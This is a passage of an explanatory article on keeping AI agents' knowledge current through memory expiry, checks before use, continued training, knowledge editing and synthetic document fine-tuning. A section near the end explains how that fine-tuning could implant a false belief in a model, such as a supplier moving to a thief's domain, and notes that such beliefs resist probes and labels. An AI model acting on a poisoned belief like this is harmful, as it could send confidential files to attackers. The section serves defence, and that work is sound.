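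The earlier cost rule can help set the expiry date. With a 0.1% yearly chance of a hostile takeover, a $50,000 loss and a check that catches 80% of takeovers, the value of checking again grows by about $40 each year after the last check. A phone call that costs $20 of staff time is therefore worth repeating after six months, and a ten-cent lookup after about a day. The phone confirmation would have stayed valid until June, but the registration is due to end in March, so the record expires in March. Ordinary software should compare the expiry date with the clock, because models judged elapsed time poorly in the TicToc tests.

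### Whether agents act on newer information

A record can also become outdated because of news that never mentions it. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested this with 400 scenarios about users' everyday lives. In one, a user says that they cycle to work every day, and months later mentions a broken leg. The researchers placed the two conversations among unrelated ones, up to 150,000 tokens (word fragments) in total, and asked three questions about each scenario, 1,200 in all:

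- **State resolution** asks directly whether the old belief still holds, such as whether the user still cycles to work.
- **Premise resistance** takes the old belief for granted, for example by requesting a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day.
- **Implicit policy adaptation** makes an ordinary request whose answer depends on the change, such as a commuting plan for the week.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. All the models except CUPMEM had the conversations in their context, though the researchers cut some unrelated ones for GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3.

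| Model | State resolution | Premise resistance | Implicit policy adaptation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5 | 22.0 | 63.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0 | 3.8 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33.0 | 1.5 | 32.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 28.8 | 0.5 | 14.5 | 14.6 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 14.8 | 0.8 | 14.0 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
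| MiniMax-M2.5 | 8.0 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.3 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| CUPMEM with GPT-4o-mini | 90.0 | 76.5 | 37.5 | 68.0 |

Models did worst when the user's question assumed the old belief. An engineer who writes "Send this to Joan Pell as usual" makes the same kind of assumption, so an agent may follow the instruction even if its memory records that she has left.

Most of the separate memory systems tested did no better than a plain model. The best, LightMem, retrieved the new information for 77.5% of the questions that assumed the old belief, but still answered 99% of those wrongly. It had rarely updated the old entry when it received the new information.

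CUPMEM, the researchers' own prototype, looks for affected memories as soon as new information comes in. It marks each one as active or stale, and marks the current state as unknown if no new information has replaced the old. "Unknown" would have been the right status for Velmar's address between the fraudulent email and the phone call. CUPMEM still answered only 37.5% of the ordinary requests correctly, so marking a memory as outdated doesn't ensure that the agent takes the change into account when it plans.

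### Which records agents choose to check

An agent with many saved records can't check them all before each decision. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave models six one-line memories and let them look up the sources of two before responding to a competitor's price cut. A targeted discount was the tempting response, but according to one memory, it had hurt customer retention and was prohibited from being used again. A newer record had withdrawn the prohibition, which a model would learn only by looking up that memory's source.

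Six models looked up the prohibition in 20% of cases, compared with 67% when Nakayashiki reworded the memory to leave the prohibition out. Their decisions followed the outdated memory in 77% of cases, and in 75% of cases both in a repeat and in a second scenario about choosing a vendor. When Nakayashiki used one of the two lookups for the outdated memory, the number of decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. The same change raised the number for ten other models from 92 to 247 out of 250.

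Showing the date of the newest source record beside each memory did not measurably change which memories the models checked. A one-sentence instruction to prefer checking memories that state a limit on one of the options raised correct decisions from 16 out of 150 to all 150. That test had three prohibitions, and the outdated one applied to the tempting option, so the instruction may help less where the outdated memory is harder to spot.

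Restrictions need expiry dates as much as approvals do. If an agent saves "Do not upload drawings, because other Harrow companies can see them", it may keep withholding files long after Harrow changes its terms.

### Old notes beside new ones

Dates are more useful when the model has both the old and new statements. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on two sets of 150 scenarios. In the first set, the model had only an outdated note and followed it 92 to 100% of the time. In the second, it also had the correct value from an authoritative source, such as a calendar that listed a meeting in Room B when the old note listed Room A. The table shows percentages for the second set.

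| Model size | Followed a plain old note | Followed an old note dated newer than the source | Correct with both items unmarked | Correct with source and date on each item | Correct with the old note removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 19 | 63 | 49 | 79 | 95 |
| 1.7B | 0 | 72 | 43 | 72 | 100 |
| 4B | 0 | 93 | 37 | 90 | 100 |
| 8B | 0 | 100 | 41 | 95 | 100 |

The larger models ignored a plain, old note but nearly always followed the most convincing version with a newer date. Making the date just one day newer caused most of the increase in how often they followed the note. Memory software that redates notes when it copies or summarizes them could therefore make an old check look current. The record should keep the date of the check itself.

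Removing the old note worked best at every size, but an agent must first recognize which note is outdated. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this using 892 facts from Wikidata that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete played for. A memory that stored every version and searched by similarity of wording ranked an outdated version first for 53% of the test questions.

A model can still answer from an outdated statement when the newest version is listed first, but showing each statement's year helps prevent this. Murshed compared two memories that put the same statement first for each of the 468 test questions. That statement was current 98.9% of the time, but one memory also returned older versions below it. Without the older versions, a Qwen2.5 model answered 98.3% of questions correctly and GLM-4.6 answered 97.9%. With them, the scores were 32.7% and 68.4%. Once each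 statement showed its year, the difference between the two memories disappeared for Qwen2.5 and shrank to 1.5 points for GLM-4.6.

Overwriting old versions also roughly halved the size of the memory, but the software had to recognize that two statements concerned the same fact. When later statements used a short name, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard, a memory that matched full names exactly returned the current version only 16.9% of the time, down from 97.2%. Approximate name matching raised this to 71.4%, and applying it to the question as well raised it to 83.1%. For suppliers, an agent can avoid much of this difficulty by putting the company number in every record.

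Overwriting can also destroy good information. Murshed rebuilt a published method called ERASE, in which a language model edits or deletes stored facts when a new one arrives. When the smaller of two models made these decisions, no version of the fact was left in the search results for 13% of questions. Giving old records an end date is safer, as long as the agent normally sees only current records.

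### Facts that lapse and return

The earlier expiry formula assumes that a fact never becomes true again once it has lapsed. But a closed road can reopen, and an API can come back after an outage. In *ERRAND*, Wu, Ding and Huang (2026) model facts that switch back and forth. Let *λ* be the rate at which a true fact lapses and *μ* the rate at which a lapsed one returns. The agent's suspicion, *q*, is the probability that the fact no longer holds as recorded. Without new observations, it changes as follows:

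*q*(*t* + *D*) = *q*\* + (*q*(*t*) − *q*\*)e^(−*kD*)

Here *q*(*t*) is the suspicion at time *t*, and *D* is the time since then. The long-run level, *q*\*, equals *λ*/(*λ* + *μ*), the share of time such a fact spends lapsed. Suspicion approaches that level at rate *k* = *λ* + *μ*.

For the fastest-changing facts in one of the tests, *λ* was 0.006 per step and *μ* was 0.020, so *k* = 0.026 and *q*\* = 0.23. If the agent has just confirmed a fact, its suspicion *q* starts at 0 and rises to 0.23 × (1 − e^(−1.3)), or about 17%, after 50 steps. After 100 steps it is 21%, whereas the one-way formula would give 45%. If the agent had instead found the fact to be false, suspicion would have fallen from 100% to 44% after 50 steps.

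ERRAND uses this estimate to decide when to check. A check could prevent a loss *l* with probability *q* if the agent relies on the fact, or restore a benefit *g* with probability 1 − *q* if it has stopped relying on it. The rule takes the smaller of *ql* and (1 − *q*)*g*, then adjusts it for how often the agent needs the fact and how long the answer will stay useful. The agent checks only if the result, divided by the number of actions the check takes, exceeds a threshold that rises when its checking budget is tight. The agent also learns from ordinary work without taking extra actions, for example by noticing that a path is open when it walks along it.

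Wu and colleagues tested the rule, ERRAND, in a simulated world with 26 stored facts and at most 12 checking actions per 100 steps. The agent succeeded on 71.9% of the relevant steps with ERRAND, compared with 61.9% when it always checked the most doubtful fact it could within the limit and 51.1% when it never checked. With no limit on checking, ERRAND used 11.0% of its steps for checks. The policy of always checking used 70.7% and succeeded less often. ERRAND did 5.0 points worse when it assumed that lapsed facts never become true again.

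The model suits an API outage better than a stolen domain. In the model, a lapsed fact becomes less suspect over time even without new evidence, but an agent should not start trusting a stolen domain again just because some domains return to their owners. Ordinary use is also weak evidence of who controls a name, unlike walking along a path, which proves that the path is open. An upload can succeed even if Velmar didn't receive the file.

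### Expiry dates, checks before use and withdrawal notices

| Method | Where it works well | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry date | Facts that end on a schedule or change at a steady rate | The fact changes the day after the check, and the agent relies on it until the record expires |
| Check at the moment of use | Irreversible actions with a cheap, independent source | The agent doesn't notice that it relies on the fact, can't reach the source, or acts after a further change |
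| Withdrawal notice | Facts that somebody is responsible for announcing | Nobody sends a notice, a fraudster sends one, or the agent's memory fails to apply it |

Fixed recheck dates depend on a good estimate of how quickly facts change. In a second simulated world, Wu and colleagues tested a schedule based on published estimates of how long facts last. Its success rate fell from 68.3% to 46.7% as the facts changed up to ten times faster, while ERRAND's fell only from 69.7% to 67.5%.

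Withdrawal notices can fail even when they reach the agent. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five memory systems a withdrawn policy and its replacement. Some systems never recorded the withdrawal, one recorded it where the application couldn't see it, and others showed it but could still return the old policy. Two systems returned both policies, one only after the researchers changed a setting. These two systems ranked the withdrawn policy first in every scenario, and agents then took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The researchers recommend checking a record's status whenever the agent reads it, and withholding it if it is no longer valid.

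That still doesn't help when a notice names only the cause of a problem, like the signing key. Wang and colleagues added a list of dependencies to each saved result and had software treat the result as unsettled if any of them failed. The agent then published 0.3% of the affected items instead of 62%, with 37% fewer checks than an agent that checked everything. When users mentioned the dependencies in a different conversation from the check, the software missed some of the links, and the agent published between 9% and 22% of the affected items.

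For Velmar, the agent should use all three methods by looking up the registration before each confidential upload, letting the whole record expire in March, and acting on any notice of an intrusion or sale in the meantime. If Velmar later reports that an intruder had also redirected its phone line before 4 December, the agent would find the domain record through the "Depends on" field, even if Velmar didn't mention the domain. *PACMI* (2026) has a separate status, "needs verification", for records that depend on changed evidence. The agent should give the domain record that status and hold any drawings until somebody has confirmed the address another way.

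## Updating the model's own knowledge

The checks and saved records described so far don't change the model's weights, so unless the agent looks up its records, it starts each new conversation believing that Velmar is independent and that Joan Pell handles the account. A developer can also update the model itself.

Harrow bought Velmar in June 2026. Other Harrow companies may now see customers' drawings, and Daniel Okoro has replaced Pell. Suppose the new terms also make Harrow liable for leaks of files sent since August 2026, while Velmar remains liable for leaks of files sent earlier. An updated model should use the new facts to answer questions about the present and still answer questions about 2025 correctly.

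The table compares five ways to supply newer knowledge. The delays are rough estimates.

| Method | How it works | Cost | Delay | What happens to the old belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Software finds documents and adds them to the model's context | A search and extra reading for every request | None, once a document exists | It stays in the weights and competes with the new text |
| Continued training | The model learns from recent text in the same way as in its original training | A training run and new safety tests | Weeks or months | It may weaken, survive or return |
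| Dated training | As above, with a date in front of each text | As above, plus finding the dates | Weeks or months | It stays, attached to its period |
| Fine-tuning on written documents | The model trains on thousands of invented documents that treat a fact as true | Generated text and a short training run for each fact | Hours or days | The new fact largely replaces it |
| Knowledge editing | Software calculates a change to a few parts of the weights | Little computing, but access to the weights | Minutes | The new fact overwrites it, often for past dates too |

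### Retrieval and questions about the past

In *RAG or Learning?*, Liu, Cao and Li (2026) tested several of these methods on real changes between January 2024 and October 2025, such as new chief executives and sports transfers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data ends in 2023. ROME, MEMIT and WISE are editing methods. LoRA fine-tuning trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

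| Method | Facts from before 2024 | One fact since 2024 | Facts since 2024 about several entities | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 46.0 | 11.3 | 1.7 | 45.5 |
| ROME | 10.8 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 44.9 |
| MEMIT | 25.2 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 42.6 |
| WISE | 46.9 | 11.1 | 1.7 | 46.5 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 35.1 | 71.2 | 10.2 | 40.3 |
| Plain retrieval | 10.8 | 80.3 | 17.0 | 45.4 |
| Chronos | 50.5 | 92.4 | 61.0 | 50.6 |

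Plain retrieval greatly improved answers about single recent facts but made answers about the past much worse. The document collection covered only events since 2024, so a question about the richest person in March 2014 retrieved text about the wrong decade, and the model seems to have relied on it.

Chronos, the researchers' own retrieval system, avoids this by having the model write notes from its own knowledge of the period, then putting those notes and the retrieved facts on one timeline. Removing the notes from a version that used GPT-4o cut its score on older facts from 64.0% to 6.3%. An agent that retrieves only Velmar's current terms could make the same kind of mistake and hold Harrow liable for a file that leaked in 2025.

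Retrieval may also work less well with stronger models. *PromptCD* (2026) reports that larger or more heavily trained models were more likely to keep using old knowledge when the correction was only in their context.

### Continued training on recent text

*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) trained six open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on web pages collected after the models' training cutoffs. It used one machine with eight H200 GPUs and tested the models on questions from daily news.

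Five of the six models improved on events after their cutoffs. The average gain was 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the largest was about 0.09. Average scores across 13 tests of general ability changed by no more than 0.01. Five models also improved on events before their cutoffs, probably because the training repeated a lot of old material. Between 60 and 70% of the web addresses in the new collections had appeared in earlier ones.

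These averages combine many gains and losses. On true-or-false questions about events after its cutoff, OLMo 2 7B went from wrong to right on 25.3% and from right to wrong on 13.1%. Across all their training set-ups, the researchers estimate that models lost about 0.6 correct answers for each one they gained. Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses. But a developer should retest what the model believes about important companies and packages after every update, because the overall score can't show which beliefs changed.

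Short, regular training runs seem sensible. Most of the improvement came in the first third of training, and using a less carefully filtered dataset almost seven times as large added little. LoRA, which trains an add-on and leaves the model's original weights unchanged, did about as well as full training when the add-on was large enough. A developer can undo a LoRA update by removing the add-on.

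Continued training would probably not help much with Velmar. The researchers chose pages for their educational value, and few such pages would name a small supplier's account manager.

### Training on dated text

Undated training text from many years may include both "LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers" and "LeBron James plays for the Lakers", with nothing to show which is current. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) put the year, for example "year: 2014", in front of each piece of news text from 2010 to 2018.

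A model trained on text labeled with its year was tested on facts that change over time, alongside a model trained on the same text without years. The model trained with years scored 29.6 out of 100 for 2010 to 2018, against 28.1, and 22.2 for 2019 and 2020, against 19.8. This small improvement shrank when the training text covered a longer period. But the model trained with years could learn from new text in about a thirtieth of the steps needed for retraining, without losing older knowledge.

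Training a model on text labelled with its date suits facts about liability, because "Velmar was liable in 2025" and "Harrow is liable now" can both be true. Li and Goyal also argue that an updated model should keep both old and new facts, and give the new one when a request calls for current information. But web pages are difficult to date, since a page may contain paragraphs from several years.

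### How direct editing works

Knowledge editing tries to change one fact without further training on a large body of text. ROME, introduced in 2022, edits one fact at a time, and its successor MEMIT can edit thousands together. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, describe the approach that both use. For Velmar's new owner, it would work like this:

1. **State the fact.** The editor writes it as a subject, a relation and an object: Velmar, owner, Harrow Tooling.
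2. **Locate it.** The editor finds the layers of the model that most affect the answer, for example by disturbing the model's internal signals and seeing which ones restore the answer when put back. These are often fairly early layers.
3. **Find the key.** Inside such a layer, a matrix of weights, *W*, turns one list of numbers into another. The input produced by the last token of "Velmar" is the key, *k*.
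4. **Find the new value.** The editor searches for an output, *v*, that makes the model most likely to continue "The owner of Velmar is" with "Harrow Tooling".
5. **Change the matrix.** The editor calculates a change, Δ, that makes the key produce the new value while disturbing other knowledge as little as possible.

To protect other knowledge, the editor collects many existing keys, *K*₀, and their outputs, *V*₀. MEMIT's method, for a single fact with equal weight on the new and old knowledge, minimizes:

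‖(*W* + Δ)*k* − *v*‖² + ‖(*W* + Δ)*K*₀ − *V*₀‖²

The first term measures the error on the new fact and the second measures the damage to existing ones. If *r* = *v* − *Wk* is the gap between the wanted output and the present one, the best change is:

Δ = *rk*ᵀ(*kk*ᵀ + *K*₀*K*₀ᵀ)⁻¹

ROME instead requires the new fact to fit exactly and then minimizes the damage.

The key comes from the company's name and contains no date, so editing the model's answer about who owns Velmar now can also change its answer about who owned it in 2025. This may partly explain why ROME and MEMIT did so badly on older facts in the *RAG or Learning?* tests. Such an edit requires access to the weights, so a business that uses a model through an API can't make one.

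### What happens after many edits

Each edit slightly disturbs the rest of the model, and the disturbances add up. Liu, Liu and colleagues made 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, one after another. MEMIT and AlphaEdit, a newer method designed to preserve existing knowledge, both failed after about 2,000. The edits and the model's general language ability deteriorated sharply. Making all 10,000 edits at once did not cause this collapse.

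The researchers then found a way to make edits one at a time with the same mathematical result as making them together, at least when each layer is edited independently. After 10,000 edits, Qwen3-8B gave the new answer to 91.3% of the edited questions on one benchmark, and its general abilities had barely declined. But it gave the new answer to only 49.0% of reworded questions and kept its original answer to only 8.8% of unrelated ones. On a second benchmark, it gave the new answer to 84.5% of reworded questions and kept its original answer to 37.2% of unrelated ones. A model can therefore keep its general abilities while many of its other beliefs change.

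Other researchers have found ways to delay the collapse. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces it to damage in the few directions of the weight matrices that matter most for general ability. Protecting those directions helped in tests of up to 20,000 edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) credits the stability of two other editing methods over 20,000 edits to a step that keeps rescaling the updates. Performance collapsed immediately without that step.

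A company sale may require many edits about the same subject, which seems harder. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) introduces a method for such edits. On Llama 3.1 8B, the method's overall score fell from 67.3% after 20 successive edits to 59.2% after 40.

### Why a change stops at the edited fact

Even a single successful edit often fails to change the answers that follow from it. The RippleEdits benchmark tests whether those answers change. The table illustrates four of its question types with the edit "Harrow owns Velmar" and gives the percentage of correct answers that *SUIT* (2025) reports for 100 edits about well-known subjects.

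| What the question requires | Example | AlphaEdit | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing another name for the subject | Who owns Velmar Components? | 100 | 13.1 |
| Drawing a direct logical conclusion | Which companies does Harrow own? | 21.0 | 18.8 |
| Adding a fact about the new owner | Where is Velmar's owner based? | 48.2 | 25.6 |
| Starting from a different subject | Who owns the company that publishes velmar-connect? | 0 | 0 |

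Scores on this kind of test can be too high. *PropMEND* (2025) found that the answer appeared word for word in the edit for 31.9% of the questions about consequences, so a model could get them right by copying.

Other ways of updating have the same weakness. *MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 methods of editing, training and retrieval on five models, using 283 recent findings from cancer research, such as one drug combination being inferior to another. Most methods helped the models repeat a finding and answer reworded questions about it, but helped much less when a question reversed the order of the two treatments. None meaningfully improved the models' open-ended reasoning about a finding or their treatment recommendations that depended on it.

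One remedy is to edit related facts together. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) describes a system that does this using a list of related facts, but the change may not reach facts missing from the list.

The model can conclude from Harrow's purchase of Velmar only that its old answers about contacts, privacy and liability have become doubtful. It still has to look up the new answers, because nobody can work out from the sale that Okoro replaced Pell or what the August terms say.

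### Teaching a fact through invented documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues had more success with synthetic document fine-tuning in *Believe It or Not* (2025). A language model writes about 40,000 articles, reports and other documents set in a world where a chosen statement is true. Another model then trains on these documents and ordinary web pages. Generating the text cost about $80 per fact, or $16 with a cheaper model.

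The researchers used false statements, so that they could tell an implanted belief from what the model already knew. They compared the method with AlphaEdit and with persuasive system prompts, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B and using 24 statements. One statement was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They tested each belief in three ways:

- **Use in other tasks.** They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery, or estimate its maintenance budget, without mentioning the false temperature.
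- **Resistance to challenge.** They told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in text that supported the belief, and had another model argue against the belief for four turns.
- **Internal representation.** They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activity to see whether it represented the false statement as true.

AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. Prompting changed how the model did related tasks, but the model often abandoned the new belief when challenged. Fine-tuning on documents usually worked in both kinds of test, except with statements that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity. Letting a reasoning model think for longer did not consistently weaken the belief.

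These results look much better than those in *MedKIT* or in Li and Goyal's tests, where training on news of a change rarely helped with indirect requests. The amount and variety of text may explain much of the difference. Li and Goyal used five invented articles per change, while Slocum and colleagues used thousands of documents, some of which described the consequences. Slocum and colleagues also used a larger model and mostly implanted one statement at a time. A developer could use the method for a few important changes, but repeating it for every supplier would be expensive. The documents about Velmar would also have to include the new terms and contacts.

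As a side effect, the updated model sometimes mentioned the new fact in answers to only distantly related questions. Adding ordinary web pages and starting each invented document with a special marker reduced this but didn't eliminate it.

### Implanting a false belief about a company

Someone could use the same method to make a model believe that Velmar had moved to a thief's domain. False statements about plausible events after the cutoff were among the easiest to implant. In a stricter test on a smaller model, the probes could not distinguish any of these statements from real knowledge.

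The researchers put a notice at the top of each document saying that it was synthetic and meant to teach the model something false. The notices weakened the model's belief in the most absurd statements but had little or no effect on its belief in plausible ones. A developer who finds false documents in the training data should therefore remove them rather than just label them.

The most direct risk comes from someone who can alter a developer's training data or who distributes a modified open model. The experiments don't show that a criminal could achieve the same result by publishing web pages. The researchers trained on roughly equal numbers of invented documents and ordinary pages, while ordinary text would make up a far larger share of a developer's normal training data.

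An agent with an implanted belief might not check it, and might defend it if the engineer objected. Software outside the model should therefore compare the address with the supplier list and registration record before every confidential upload.

### The argument for continual learning

Continual learning means updating a model's weights regularly as the world changes. Phukan and colleagues, who built BlindToChange, support it because an agent can't check for a condition it never thinks of. In their example, drought spoils a safari. An agent that already knows about the drought can easily infer that visitors will see fewer animals, but one that doesn't would have to think of drought among the countless things that could spoil the trip.

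The model doesn't need to remember every detail. If it has learned that an official is seriously ill or that an election is due, it may check who holds the post. Likewise, a model whose training data mentioned that Velmar was looking for a buyer might check who owns the company now. Training also spreads the cost over all users, while an agent that searches has to pay for each search.

This argument is weakest where it assumes that a model will use what it learns even when a request doesn't mention it. The safari request is an indirect probe, the kind of test that Li and Goyal's models almost always failed. *Believe It or Not* shows that training can produce this ability, but the training used thousands of documents for each fact. An ordinary news collection might contain only a few reports about one drought.

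Every update also has its own cutoff. Suppose a developer releases a new version every three months, two months after its training data ends. While each version is in use, its knowledge of major news would be two to five months old, or 3.5 months on average. At the turnover rate for large companies, the chance that a remembered chief executive has left would then be about 3%, compared with 10% after 11 months. But checking Velmar's domain before sending the drawings would still be worth about $12, far more than the ten cents a lookup costs. Knowledge of a small supplier could also be much older than 3.5 months if nobody had written about that supplier recently.

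Some changes end before any update could include them, as the three-hour axios hijack did, and others go unreported for months, like the backdoor in the WordPress plugins. A model trained on news of a hijack could also keep treating the package as unsafe after its owner had recovered it. Phukan and colleagues accept that no training schedule can keep a model fully current and expect developers to combine training with checks.

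### Which method suits which change

Continued training is the best choice for slow, widely reported changes, such as a large company's new name or a reform of local government. Adding dates to the training text should help the model keep the old facts for questions about the past. Fine-tuning on synthetic documents may be worthwhile for the few changes that affect many tasks, if someone confirms the facts first. Direct editing is harder to recommend, because the model often doesn't apply the new fact in related answers, and the edit can alter unrelated ones.

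Retrieval is better for anything that may change between model releases, including contacts, prices, API calls and terms of service. The agent should retrieve dated documents and keep older versions, so it can tell which terms applied when the engineer sent a file. For Velmar, the agent should look up Okoro's name and the August terms when it needs them, even if it runs on a later model that has learned about the sale.

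When a domain, package or account becomes unsafe, the operator should block it in software outside the model. A block on axios 1.14.1 could take effect within minutes, would work even if the model still trusted the package, and would leave the genuine releases available. If the operator had blocked a whole domain or account, they could lift the block once the owner regained control. A later training run can teach the model what happened, but the block should stay in place until somebody confirms that the danger is over.
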